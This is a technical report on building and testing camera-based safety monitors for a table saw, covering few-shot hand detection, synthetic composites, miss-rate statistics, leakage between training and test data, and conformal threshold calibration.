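# Safety monitors trained on few labelled images and synthetic composites

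## What a camera-based safety monitor does

A safety monitor is a component that checks for danger and triggers a safe state or an alarm. A camera-based monitor analyses images for hazards such as a hand near a saw blade, a spill on a shop floor, a gun in a corridor or a person in the path of a vehicle. The safe state is the condition the monitor puts the system into when it detects a hazard, such as a lowered blade or a stopped robot. For some hazards, such as a gun, a machine can't bring about a safe state, so the monitor can only alert people.

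Many safety monitors need no camera or machine learning. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an industrial robot that measures the distance to any obstacle with a laser and compares it with the robot's braking distance. They add that a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that relied on one would have to stop for everything. The problem is worse for a saw, because the board has to reach the blade. A monitor that acts before contact therefore has to tell the board from a hand, which is why it uses a camera and a neural network trained on example pictures to recognise hands.

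### One frame, from camera to blade

This report's running example is an invented monitor with a fixed camera above a saw, pointing down at the blade and the table around it. Each picture, or frame, goes to a detector, a neural network that returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("hand") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The monitor discards boxes that score below a threshold, say 0.5. If a remaining box reaches into the danger zone around the blade, the monitor fires and the blade drops. Otherwise, the blade keeps turning and the monitor processes the next frame.

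Real systems follow the same chain. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a camera above a meat-cutting robot. A ready-made Google network marks 21 points on each hand, and the robot stops if any point is inside the warning zone. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used a laser scanner instead of a camera on an electric-motor production line. Their network estimates which five-centimetre cubes of space around the robot contain an obstacle. The robot stops when obstacles fill more than 0.1% of an inner zone, and slows to 70% of its speed when they appear only in the outer one. The robot worked without a fence for a little over five hours while people came and went. This showed that the chain works on a factory floor, but the run was much too short to measure how often the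 monitor would miss someone. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

The confidence score is often not a true probability. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of these as digits with a score of 0.95 or more. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore a setting that somebody has to choose, and it does not mean "more likely than not".

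The monitor also has little time to react. A slipping hand can move at two metres per second, a speed that the trade magazine Furniture Production reports as a test condition for one certified saw. At ten frames per second, that hand moves 20 centimetres between frames. Lowering the blade can take up to a quarter of a second, according to the manufacturer's figure in Altendorf's *World First*, and in that time the hand can move up to another half metre. The monitor therefore has to trigger early, while the hand is still in a part of the table where operators often put their hands during normal work.

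Waiting for confirmation adds to the delay. In *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024), interference between sensors produced false signals lasting two to four frames, so the robots stopped only after more than four positive frames in a row. The paper also allows for stopping at the first positive frame where safety comes before efficiency. At ten frames per second, waiting for a fifth positive frame would delay the saw's stop by 0.4 seconds, during which the hand would travel 80 centimetres.

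### Hazard monitors and model monitors

The saw's monitor is a hazard monitor because it looks for the hazard itself. A model monitor instead checks another learned model and rejects inputs or outputs on which that model should not be trusted.

Model monitors are needed because detectors make errors. Cheng and colleagues list four: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, assigning the wrong class and getting the size wrong. The correct answer isn't available during operation, so software can only infer an error indirectly, for instance from a second sensor, inconsistency over time or the network's internal activity.

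In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) study what they call silent failures, where a person is in view and the detector returns nothing. Their monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a warning. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor had a false rejection rate of 5%, where a false rejection is an image it rejected although the detector had missed nobody.

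The monitor only rejected images and did not find any of the undetected people. Even in the images it accepted, roughly one person in six or seven stayed undetected. Something else has to handle the rejected images. According to Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, the usual options are that a simpler and safer system takes over, a human takes over, or the machine goes into a fail-safe mode.

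Model monitors differ in what they check. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by the threat they address:

- Operational design domain monitoring checks the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. At the saw, that could be a minimum light level.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ from the training data.
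- Out-of-model-scope detection flags inputs on which the model will err, whether or not they resemble the training data.

This report covers both hazard monitors and model monitors, because a hand detector trained on very few images is the kind of model that needs a second check. A model monitor needs its own training data. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of photographs, each labelled for whether the detector had missed someone, and no workshop has a dataset like that.

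### Counting misses and false alarms

Measuring a detector takes test images in which a person has drawn the true box around every hand. The usual yardstick for comparing a predicted box with a true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe the standard bookkeeping. A prediction that overlaps a true box by more than some limit, commonly 0.5, is a true positive (TP), and each true box can match only one prediction. Leftover predictions are false positives (FP), and leftover true boxes are false negatives (FN). Then:

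- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported hands that are real;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real hands that the detector reports;
- miss rate = 1 − recall.

The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor fires with no hazard present, per image or per hour. A rate that looks low per image can be high per hour. A monitor that fires on 5 of 500 empty frames has a false-alarm rate of 1% per image, but at ten frames per second it would fire on 360 frames an hour, which is too many for anyone to tolerate on a saw.

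All these figures change with the threshold. Developers who want one number for the whole detector use mean average precision (mAP). The calculation ranks all predicted boxes from highest to lowest confidence, plots precision against recall along the ranking, and takes the area under the curve (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). That area is the average precision (AP) for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes. If hands are the only class, AP and mAP are the same. A common variant, mAP@0.5:0.95, averages over increasingly strict overlap limits, so detectors that draw tight boxes score higher. Tightness matters little at a saw, because a loose box around a hand also makes the blade drop.

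An invented example shows what the number can leave out. The test images contain ten hands, six bare and four gloved. Detector A puts a correct box on all ten, scoring the bare hands above 0.8 and the gloved hands between 0.2 and 0.4. Its false boxes all score below 0.1. Detector B scores nine hands above 0.8, returns no box for the tenth, and has no false boxes.

| | AP | Miss rate at threshold 0.5 | Miss rate at threshold 0.15 |
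|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |
| Detector B | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

AP depends only on the order of the scores. A has a perfect AP because it scores every real hand above every false box, yet it misses four in ten hands at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold would fix that, but no change of threshold would fix B, even though most developers would be pleased with its AP of 0.9.

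Both faults occur in practice. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the threshold needed to detect everyone in the foreground varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design. Some detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01. AP can't be used to choose the threshold because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, discarding boxes can only shrink the area under the curve, so AP is always highest with no threshold. One detector in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), with an area of 0.950 under its curve, had the opposite fault. At a threshold of 0.05, it found 97% of the apples but also reported 5,061 false ones, giving a precision of 0.22.

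Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, compared six small detectors meant to warn blind or distracted pedestrians of obstacles. The one with the best mAP missed 12.0% of obstacles, and another, with a slightly lower mAP, missed 11.1%. With one training run per detector, a gap that small could be chance. The differences between classes are much less likely to be. No detector missed any of the 25 fire hydrants in the test, but on average they missed about a third of the dustbins. Zandi and colleagues conclude that detectors should be chosen by recall, since a false warning only gives the user a needless buzz. That reasoning applies only partly to the saw, where a false alarm ruins a cut and an operator who has lost enough cuts will try to turn the monitor off.

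It also matters whether misses are counted per frame or per event. A hand moving towards the blade appears in a run of nearly identical frames, so a miss rate of 10% per frame could mean that the monitor detects every approach a moment late, or that it misses one approach in ten entirely. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot, therefore proposes counting events, and defining a timely detection before the test.

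### Why pictures of the hazard are scarce

Training images of an operator slipping towards a running saw blade are hard to collect because staging them is too dangerous and real accidents are rare. Of 971,547 occupational accidents reported in 2019, 1,554 (0.16%) involved sliding table saws, according to Furniture Production. These were spread over many workshops, so a camera in any one of them could run for years without recording an accident. Privacy is another obstacle because a camera that films the saw all day also films the people who work there, and they may object to anyone keeping the recordings.

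The invented workshop has 60 labelled frames of hands, from 6 recording sessions with 3 operators, and 500 frames without hands, which were easy to get. The 60 frames are less useful than 60 independent frames would be, because frames from one session have the same light and sleeves, and usually the same pair of hands.

Developers have several ways to work with a small set of labelled images. Few-shot training starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and adapts it using a handful to a few dozen labelled examples. Composite images place a cut-out hand into another scene, such as a frame that had no hand in it. Rendered images come from 3D graphics, and generated images come from an image-generating model. Both can show a hand where it would be unsafe to put a real one.

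Kim and colleagues relied heavily on simulated data. They used less than eight minutes of real recordings, which contained no people, and every obstacle in the training data was a simulated box of random size and motion. When trained on simulation alone, the network reported obstacles in empty space, so they used the real recordings to correct this. From those recordings, the network could learn what an empty workspace looks like to the scanner, but not what a real person looks like.

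### How the scene in use differs

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it receives in use. Three kinds matter most for the saw.

In an appearance shift, the same things look different, for example because the operator puts on gloves, sawdust settles on the lens, or low sun comes through the window. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then used on people in winter clothes. *mmHand* (2026) describes grease and fine dust building up on lenses in food plants until cameras can no longer locate hands. The paper argues for a radar system, however, so its writers have reason to emphasise this problem.

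Occlusion means something hides part of an object, such as a board covering half the hand that pushes it. This is common in normal saw use, so a test set with only fully visible hands would leave out much of what the monitor has to handle.

In a rare configuration, familiar objects appear in an unusual pose, combination or place. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck. At a saw, a hand might reach in from the far side of the blade, perhaps to pull away an offcut. The detector may have been trained on images of hands and saws, but none showing this arrangement.

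A threshold chosen on familiar images does not guarantee a miss rate when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about two studies of driving detectors, both of which set their thresholds on images like the training ones and kept them for changed conditions. Detector A would have appeared faultless if tested only on bare hands.

Suppose the workshop trains its detector on some of the 60 frames, and the detector finds every hand in the rest and raises no alarm on any of the 500 empty frames. The operator still has to decide whether to work as though the blade will drop. What would justify relying on such a monitor?

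## Setting the required miss rate and the number of real test images

Finding every hand in a few dozen frames is a good sign, but whether it is enough depends on the miss rate the workshop can accept. The workshop should set that rate before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the detector achieved.

### From an accident rate to a miss rate

Suppose hands slide towards the blade D times a year and the monitor misses a share p of those events. If every miss ends in an injury, the saw injures someone D × p times a year. A workshop that tolerates at most A injuries a year therefore needs a miss rate p no higher than A / D.

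In the running example, one hand a year slides towards the blade, and the workshop accepts one injury in 100 years. The highest acceptable miss rate is then 0.01 / 1 = 1%. A detection that comes too late for the blade to drop counts as a miss.

Testing the accident rate directly would take too long. To show a rate below one injury in 100 years with 95% confidence, the workshop would need about 300 years of injury-free sawing. Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. By its formula, a self-driving car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse. Testing the monitor is much quicker because every trial starts with a hand in danger.

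The number of dangerous events is uncertain. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) accounts for this by putting separate confidence limits on how often a car meets an obstacle and how often its perception fails. Suppose the workshop logged four near misses in four years. The average is one a year, but the 97.5% upper limit is about 2.6 a year, which lowers the acceptable miss rate to 0.39%. The workshop then has to show with 97.5% confidence that the monitor's miss rate is no higher than this, so that both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence.

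The detector can't use up the whole 1% failure allowance, because the camera can also fail and the blade can jam. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) derives a smaller allowance for the learned part from the target in IEC 61508, a standard for safety functions. For a function that acts on demand, such as an emergency stop, that target is a probability of failure each time someone needs it.

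Kläs and colleagues also assume that the learned part always fails outside the stated conditions. If 0.5% of dangerous events happen in such conditions, for example with a broken lamp, the detector's miss rate in the remaining events can be at most (0.01 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or about 0.5%. If that share reaches 1%, no detector is good enough, and the workshop has to stop the saw from running in those conditions. They note that the share usually can't be determined from statistics alone, so somebody with experience has to estimate it pessimistically.

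The stated conditions therefore have to be specific enough to check. Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*, did this for a real hand detector with a camera above a saw table. They list conditions as factors, each with a few levels, under four headings: actors, activities, environment and sensors. In their demonstration, cut-resistant gloves, heavy sawdust and low light all lowered recall. A table for the invented workshop might look like this:

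| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand covering | bare | thin work glove | cut-resistant glove |
| Light | normal | dim | low sun across the table |
| Dust | none | light | heavy |
| Occlusion | hand fully visible | fingers hidden | most of the hand hidden |
| Pose | flat on the board | gripping an edge | reaching in from the far side |

### What a test without misses shows

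If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is high enough to push that chance below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, and the tester can rule out such a p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Twenty trials without a miss give an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate, and thirty give 9.5%. To show that the miss rate is at most 1%, the workshop needs 299 trials without a miss, and to show 0.1% it needs 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gets the same figure of 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models.

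If the monitor misses some hazards, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k misses in n trials, its upper end is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the miss rate at which k or more would have that probability. For one miss in 20 trials, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. A safety requirement concerns only the upper end, so the whole 5% can go there. This gives the limits below, which match the zero-failure bound in the first column:

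| Trials | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

To show a miss rate of at most 1%, a tester needs 473 trials if one miss is allowed and 628 if two are. The tester has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding trials after each miss would give even a bad monitor several chances to pass.

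Only images that contain the hazard count towards these numbers. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss fewer than 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images, all containing a stop sign, it may miss at most 148. The workshop's 500 frames without hands cannot be used to estimate the miss rate, but they do put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. With no alarm on any of them, that limit is 0.6% per frame, which at ten frames per second still allows about 215 false alarms an hour.

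### Frames that resemble each other

The bound assumes independent trials, which frames from the same recording session are not. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of frames and m is the number per session. The correlation ρ measures how similar the detector's results are for frames from the same session. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different sessions, and 1 if the detector always finds either all the hands in a session or none of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the divisor, called the design effect, to the statistician Kish in 1965.

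If 300 frames come from 10 sessions and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so they count as about 19 independent frames. If the monitor makes no misses, 300 independent frames would establish a miss rate below 1%, but 19 establish only that it is below about 15%. The same 300 frames spread over 100 sessions would count as 150, which lowers the limit to 2%. It is therefore better to record a few frames on many days, with different people and gloves, than to leave the camera running.

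Choosing ρ is difficult. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that for a threshold the relevant ρ is the correlation between results (above or below the threshold), not between scores. The two can differ a lot. In one of Noonan's constructed examples, the scores are uncorrelated, yet clustering raises the variance by 44%. We also can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, because every result is the same. Noonan also warns that the effective sample size describes variance and is not an exact substitute for n in a guarantee, so the "about 15%" above is a rough figure.

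A cautious tester can assume ρ = 1 and count sessions instead of frames. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) similarly advises treating the number of subjects as the main sample size when the claim is about new subjects. The 10 sessions then give an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate. The invented workshop's 60 frames come from 6 sessions, which would give a limit of 39% even if the workshop used every frame for testing. Those frames include only three operators, so they support almost no claim about any other operator.

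Sessions of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further. Noonan replaces m with the sum of the squared session sizes divided by the number of frames, an average that gives long sessions more weight. If one session supplied 40 of the 60 frames and five others supplied 4 each, m would be 28 instead of 10. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size would fall from about 11 to about 4.

### Why composites cannot fill the gap

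A test on composites cannot establish the miss rate for real hands at the saw. A developer could quickly make 3,000 test images by pasting the hands from the 60 frames into empty scenes. If the detector found every hand, the formula would give a miss rate below 0.1%. That figure would be wrong because the images would still contain only 60 pictures of hands, from 3 people. They would also be a sample of the pasting program's output, so the limit would apply only to composites.

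A correction factor would not help, because detectors score higher on synthetic images than on real ones in some cases and lower in others. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared detectors on real and synthetic drone images. With road debris, all four detectors scored lower on the synthetic images, and the best detector stayed the best. With traffic, all four scored higher on the synthetic images and a different one came first, although Zhi and colleagues did not check whether chance could explain the change.

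Carefully simulated images can come close to real ones. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) used a model of camera noise to make synthetic low-light photographs of people. A person detector had about the same mAP on these as on real ones, but its scores still differed under a stricter overlap threshold. This comparison required real low-light photographs, and a workshop with enough real photographs for such a check could use them to test its monitor directly.

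Synthetic images are still useful for finding faults. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this use a probe, in which the tester changes one thing in an image and sees whether the detector fails. Steckhan and colleagues built their tool for this purpose. If the detector misses a hand after the tool has repainted it with a glove, the workshop knows to photograph real gloves next. If the detector finds the hand, the result doesn't count as a trial when measuring the miss rate.

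The trials still needed must use real hands. People can safely reach across the table with the blade removed, on different days and in different gloves. These images still lack the speed and surprise of a real slip, so even 299 of them would show a 1% miss rate only for staged reaches.

### Dividing the frames by session

The test frames also have to be new to the detector. Many developers shuffle all their frames and set some aside at random. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them this way, with 70% for training and 30% for validation. With video, this puts near-copies in both sets, so a detector can score well by memorizing the background, as *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) explains for drone footage.

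The size of the error varies widely. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained a very small network to find people in thermal images taken from the air. It found 32.7% of them on the published split, where every recording block had frames in both the training and test sets, and 12.3% when they held out whole blocks. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some of the detector's settings using frames from the held-out blocks.

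Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) photographed 172 pieces of waste many times each for *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* Splitting the photos at random overstated the score by 15 to 19 percentage points for networks trained from scratch, but by only 1 to 2 points for three pretrained ones. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) put near-copies of test images back into a training set of several hundred thousand pictures of computer hardware. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points on labels made by people, but by 3 points on labels made by a model, because the copies had taught the network the labelling model's mistakes.

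The saw's detector starts from a pretrained network, so its error may be closer to 2 percentage points than to 20. But when the required miss rate is 1%, an error of 2 points is enough to make a failing detector pass.

Training on the early part of each session and testing on the late part can still inflate the test score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways to split film scenes for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The score was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time and 16.16 on new scenes. The split by time removed only a quarter of the inflation because the characters, materials and lighting stayed the same within each scene.

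The workshop should therefore assign each session as a whole to training, setting the threshold or testing. With ten frames per session, each purpose could have two sessions, or 20 frames. If each operator recorded two sessions, the test could use an operator who appears in none of the other frames. Twenty training frames are very few, but moving a session from the test to training would further weaken an already weak test. Even if the detector finds all 20 test hands, the upper limit on its miss rate is 13.9% for independent frames and about 56% at ρ = 0.5.

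Composites can undo this separation without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer cuts a hand out of a session 2 frame and pastes it into 50 training images, while the next frame from session 2 is in the test set. The detector has then trained on that hand, sleeve and lighting 50 times. Backgrounds cause the same problem. If the developer uses an empty frame from session 5 as a training background and the test set contains hands from session 5, the detector has already learned what that table looks like without a hand.

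Checking for duplicate files doesn't reveal photographs shared between the training and test sets, because every composite is a new file. In *Only Means Only*, Buljić and Muminović (2026) examined a benchmark for programs that match a pasted object's colours to its new scene. The benchmark's makers had promised to keep each photograph in only one of the two sets, but 1,399 photographs were in both, and 24.6% of the test composites came from them. The programs' error was two to five times as high on the other test composites, but most of that gap arose because the shared photographs came almost entirely from one of the four source collections. Within that collection the ratio was about 1.5, and after also matching for object size, Buljić and Muminović detected no difference. They leave open whether the sharing changes what a model learns.

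The remedy takes little work in any case. The developer assigns each session to training or test before cutting anything out, records the source session of every hand and background, and uses none from the test sessions in the training composites. The 500 empty frames need the same treatment.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A fixed threshold such as 0.5 gives no control over the miss rate. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public detectors on the same test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%.

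Sandireddy instead set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that uses the scores of real hazards held back from training. For the saw, the score of a frame is the highest confidence of any box reaching into the danger zone, or 0 if there is none. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target miss rate α and sort the scores of the n calibration hazards from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
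3. Set the threshold to the k-th lowest score and fire at that score or above. If k is 0, fire on every frame.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the next hazard and the calibration hazards were equally likely to come in any order. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below the k-th lowest calibration score with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

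With 20 calibration hazards and a target miss rate of 5%, k is 1.05 rounded down to 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores. The guaranteed miss rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. For any target below 1/21, k is 0 and the blade would never stay up. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes the general rule, which averages the losses over the calibration examples and one unseen example, for which it assumes the worst. Here the unseen example is the next hazard, which the calculation counts as a miss even if the monitor misses none of the 20. A guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 calibration hazards.

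For the two invented detectors from the previous section, the rule sets Detector A's threshold at the score of its lowest-scoring gloved hand, somewhere above 0.2, where it has no false alarms. Detector B returned no box for one of its ten hands, so with a target of 10%, that hand sets the threshold at 0 and the monitor fires all the time. Sandireddy saw the same problem with real detectors. Some images of fire and smoke produced no box, which helps explain why stricter targets caused many more false alarms. False alarms occurred on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images at a 5% target, and on 6.7% to 21.9% at a 1% target.

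The guarantee is also only an average over all the calibration sets the workshop might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows that the result for any one set varies around that average according to a known distribution. With the threshold at the lowest of 20 independent scores, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^20. It has a 36% chance of exceeding 5% and a 5% chance of exceeding 13.9%. The 13.9% figure is the same as the zero-failure limit for 20 trials, and the two limits match for any n. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 1%, the workshop needs 299 calibration hazards, rather than the 99 needed for an average of 1%.

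Using several frames from the same session weakens even the average guarantee. Noonan points out that pooled scores from separate groups are generally not exchangeable with a score from a new group, so the 4.8% does not strictly hold for 20 frames from two sessions. The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of hazard separately. With Sandireddy's 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which was offset by lower miss rates on easier images. At the saw, a low miss rate on bare hands could likewise offset a high one on gloved hands.

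Some conformal methods for detectors would not protect a hand that the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study of railway signals that kept the confidence threshold fixed and calibrated how far to enlarge the boxes. Enlarging boxes can't help in an image where the detector found nothing, and two of the study's three detectors could not meet the target.

The 20 calibration frames cannot also serve as the test. Setting the threshold at their lowest score guarantees that the monitor fires on all 20, so scoring them again would show no misses even for a useless detector. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) set the threshold this way in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, for software that estimates shoppers' ages, but they warn that choosing it after the test can make the reliability claim optimistic. The lowest score also depends on a single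 image. In their simulation, one outlier made the threshold from 600 samples stricter than the one from 1,500.

The workshop therefore sets the threshold on one pair of sessions and tests it on another. A threshold may also stop working when the camera moves to a new place. At new locations, Venkat and Anjali's standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended, which is a reason to recalibrate after installation.

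### Combinations of conditions

A random sample of hazards may contain few gloved hands in dim light, and none with heavy dust as well. Hand covering, light, dust and occlusion, at three levels each, make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Testing all of them is a lot of work, but nine cases are enough to include every pair of levels:

| Case | Hand covering | Light | Dust | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
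| 1 | bare | normal | none | fully visible |
| 2 | bare | dim | light | mostly hidden |
| 3 | bare | low sun | heavy | fingers hidden |
| 4 | work glove | normal | light | fingers hidden |
| 5 | work glove | dim | heavy | fully visible |
| 6 | work glove | low sun | none | mostly hidden |
| 7 | cut-resistant glove | normal | heavy | mostly hidden |
| 8 | cut-resistant glove | dim | none | fingers hidden |
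| 9 | cut-resistant glove | low sun | light | fully visible |

Any two columns together contain all nine pairs of their levels. A table with this property is called a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. Adding pose as a fifth factor raises the number of combinations to 243, but the smallest pairwise table has only 11 cases.

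The saving depends on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures come from only a few conditions acting together. The nine cases include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels. For example, no case has a cut-resistant glove in dim light with heavy dust, although each pair of those conditions appears in at least one case. If the detector works under any two of them but fails under all three, this test will not reveal the failure.

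Coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. If "dust" means both dust on the table and dust on the lens, the table above can be complete without any case of a dirty lens over a clean table. A condition that nobody listed, such as a tattoo or a missing finger, is not covered. *M³-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

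Nine trials are also too few to estimate the miss rate well, since even with no misses the upper limit is 28%. The workshop can meet both aims by spreading its 299 trials evenly over the nine cases. Each pair of levels then gets about 33 trials and each single level about 100. If the trials are independent and the monitor misses nothing, the upper limit is about 9% for each pair, 3% for each level and 1% overall. The 1% applies to an even mix of the nine cases, so a workshop where most slips happen with heavy gloves in winter light would need to give those cases more of the trials.

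## Training a detector from a few labelled images

The workshop reserves two sessions for choosing the threshold and two for the test, which leaves 20 frames for training. Its detector is pretrained, so these frames only have to adapt it to hands at this saw. A network with random starting weights would learn almost nothing useful from so few frames.

### Why a few dozen labels can be enough

Most layers of a detector convert the image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the edges, textures and shapes in each region. The last layers use these features to score each region for each class and to adjust its bounding box. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection* that features learned from common classes should also work for new ones, because the feature layers are not specific to any class.

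In their detector, each class has a list of weights w, as long as a region's feature list f, and the region's score for that class is

score = 20 × (f · w) / (|f| |w|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors f and w. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A final step converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1.

If the pretrained features of hands already point in roughly one direction, and those of boards and offcuts point in others, a few labelled examples can show which direction belongs to hands. But if a dusty grey glove has nearly the same features as a dusty grey board, no choice of w will reliably separate them, however many labels the workshop adds.

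Hands are a fairly favourable case, because general photographs are full of people. Deng, Lin and Long (2022), in *Object Occlusion of Adding New Categories in Objection Detection*, note that COCO's "person" boxes occasionally show only a close-up of hands. Gloved hands seen from directly above a saw are presumably much rarer in COCO.

### Five ways to use the labels

Before 2020, many few-shot detectors relied on meta-learning, which trains a network on many small artificial tasks so that it can learn a new class quickly. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method. They first trained a detector on 15 of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Then they froze everything except the last layers and trained those on a few examples of every class, old and new, at a twentieth of the original learning rate.

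With ten labelled examples per new class, freezing the features gave an average precision (AP) of 56.0 out of 100 on the five new classes, compared with 45.5 for fine-tuning the whole network. With one example per class, the scores were 39.8 and 15.2. On a second set of new classes, the two methods scored almost the same with ten examples, at 39.1 and 38.8. The new classes came from the same kind of photographs as the old ones, so the frozen features suited them.

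If a camera pointing down at a saw needs different features, the developer can fine-tune every weight at a low learning rate, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. Small detectors can learn this way, but the results vary widely. In *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (2026), a small real-time detector trained on 20 examples per class reached an mAP@0.5 of 0.576 on one surface-defect dataset and 0.305 on a circuit-board defect dataset.

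Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025) had much less success in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*. They replaced the last layer of another real-time detector and fine-tuned it on video frames of toy cars, cans and packaged food. On objects not seen in training, it scored 0.037 with 200 frames and 0.47 with 10,000. Using 200 composites made from the training objects gave 0.35, so the small number of images can't fully explain the low score with 200 frames. The video frames were probably too similar to each other.

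A third method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. At rank 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so the developer trains only 16,000 numbers. After training, the developer can add BA to W once and run the network as fast as before.

Too high a rank can reduce accuracy. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to 20 specialised image collections, including aerial, industrial and medical ones. With ten examples per class, the average mAP peaked at 14.2 out of 100 at rank 64 and fell to 13.6 at rank 128. Training only one to three artificial words in the prompt, with all the model's weights frozen, also gave 14.2.

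*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grounding DINO, a specialist detector that takes class names as text, reached 33.4 on the same 20 collections after ordinary fine-tuning. The specialist was therefore a much better starting point for drawing boxes than the general model.

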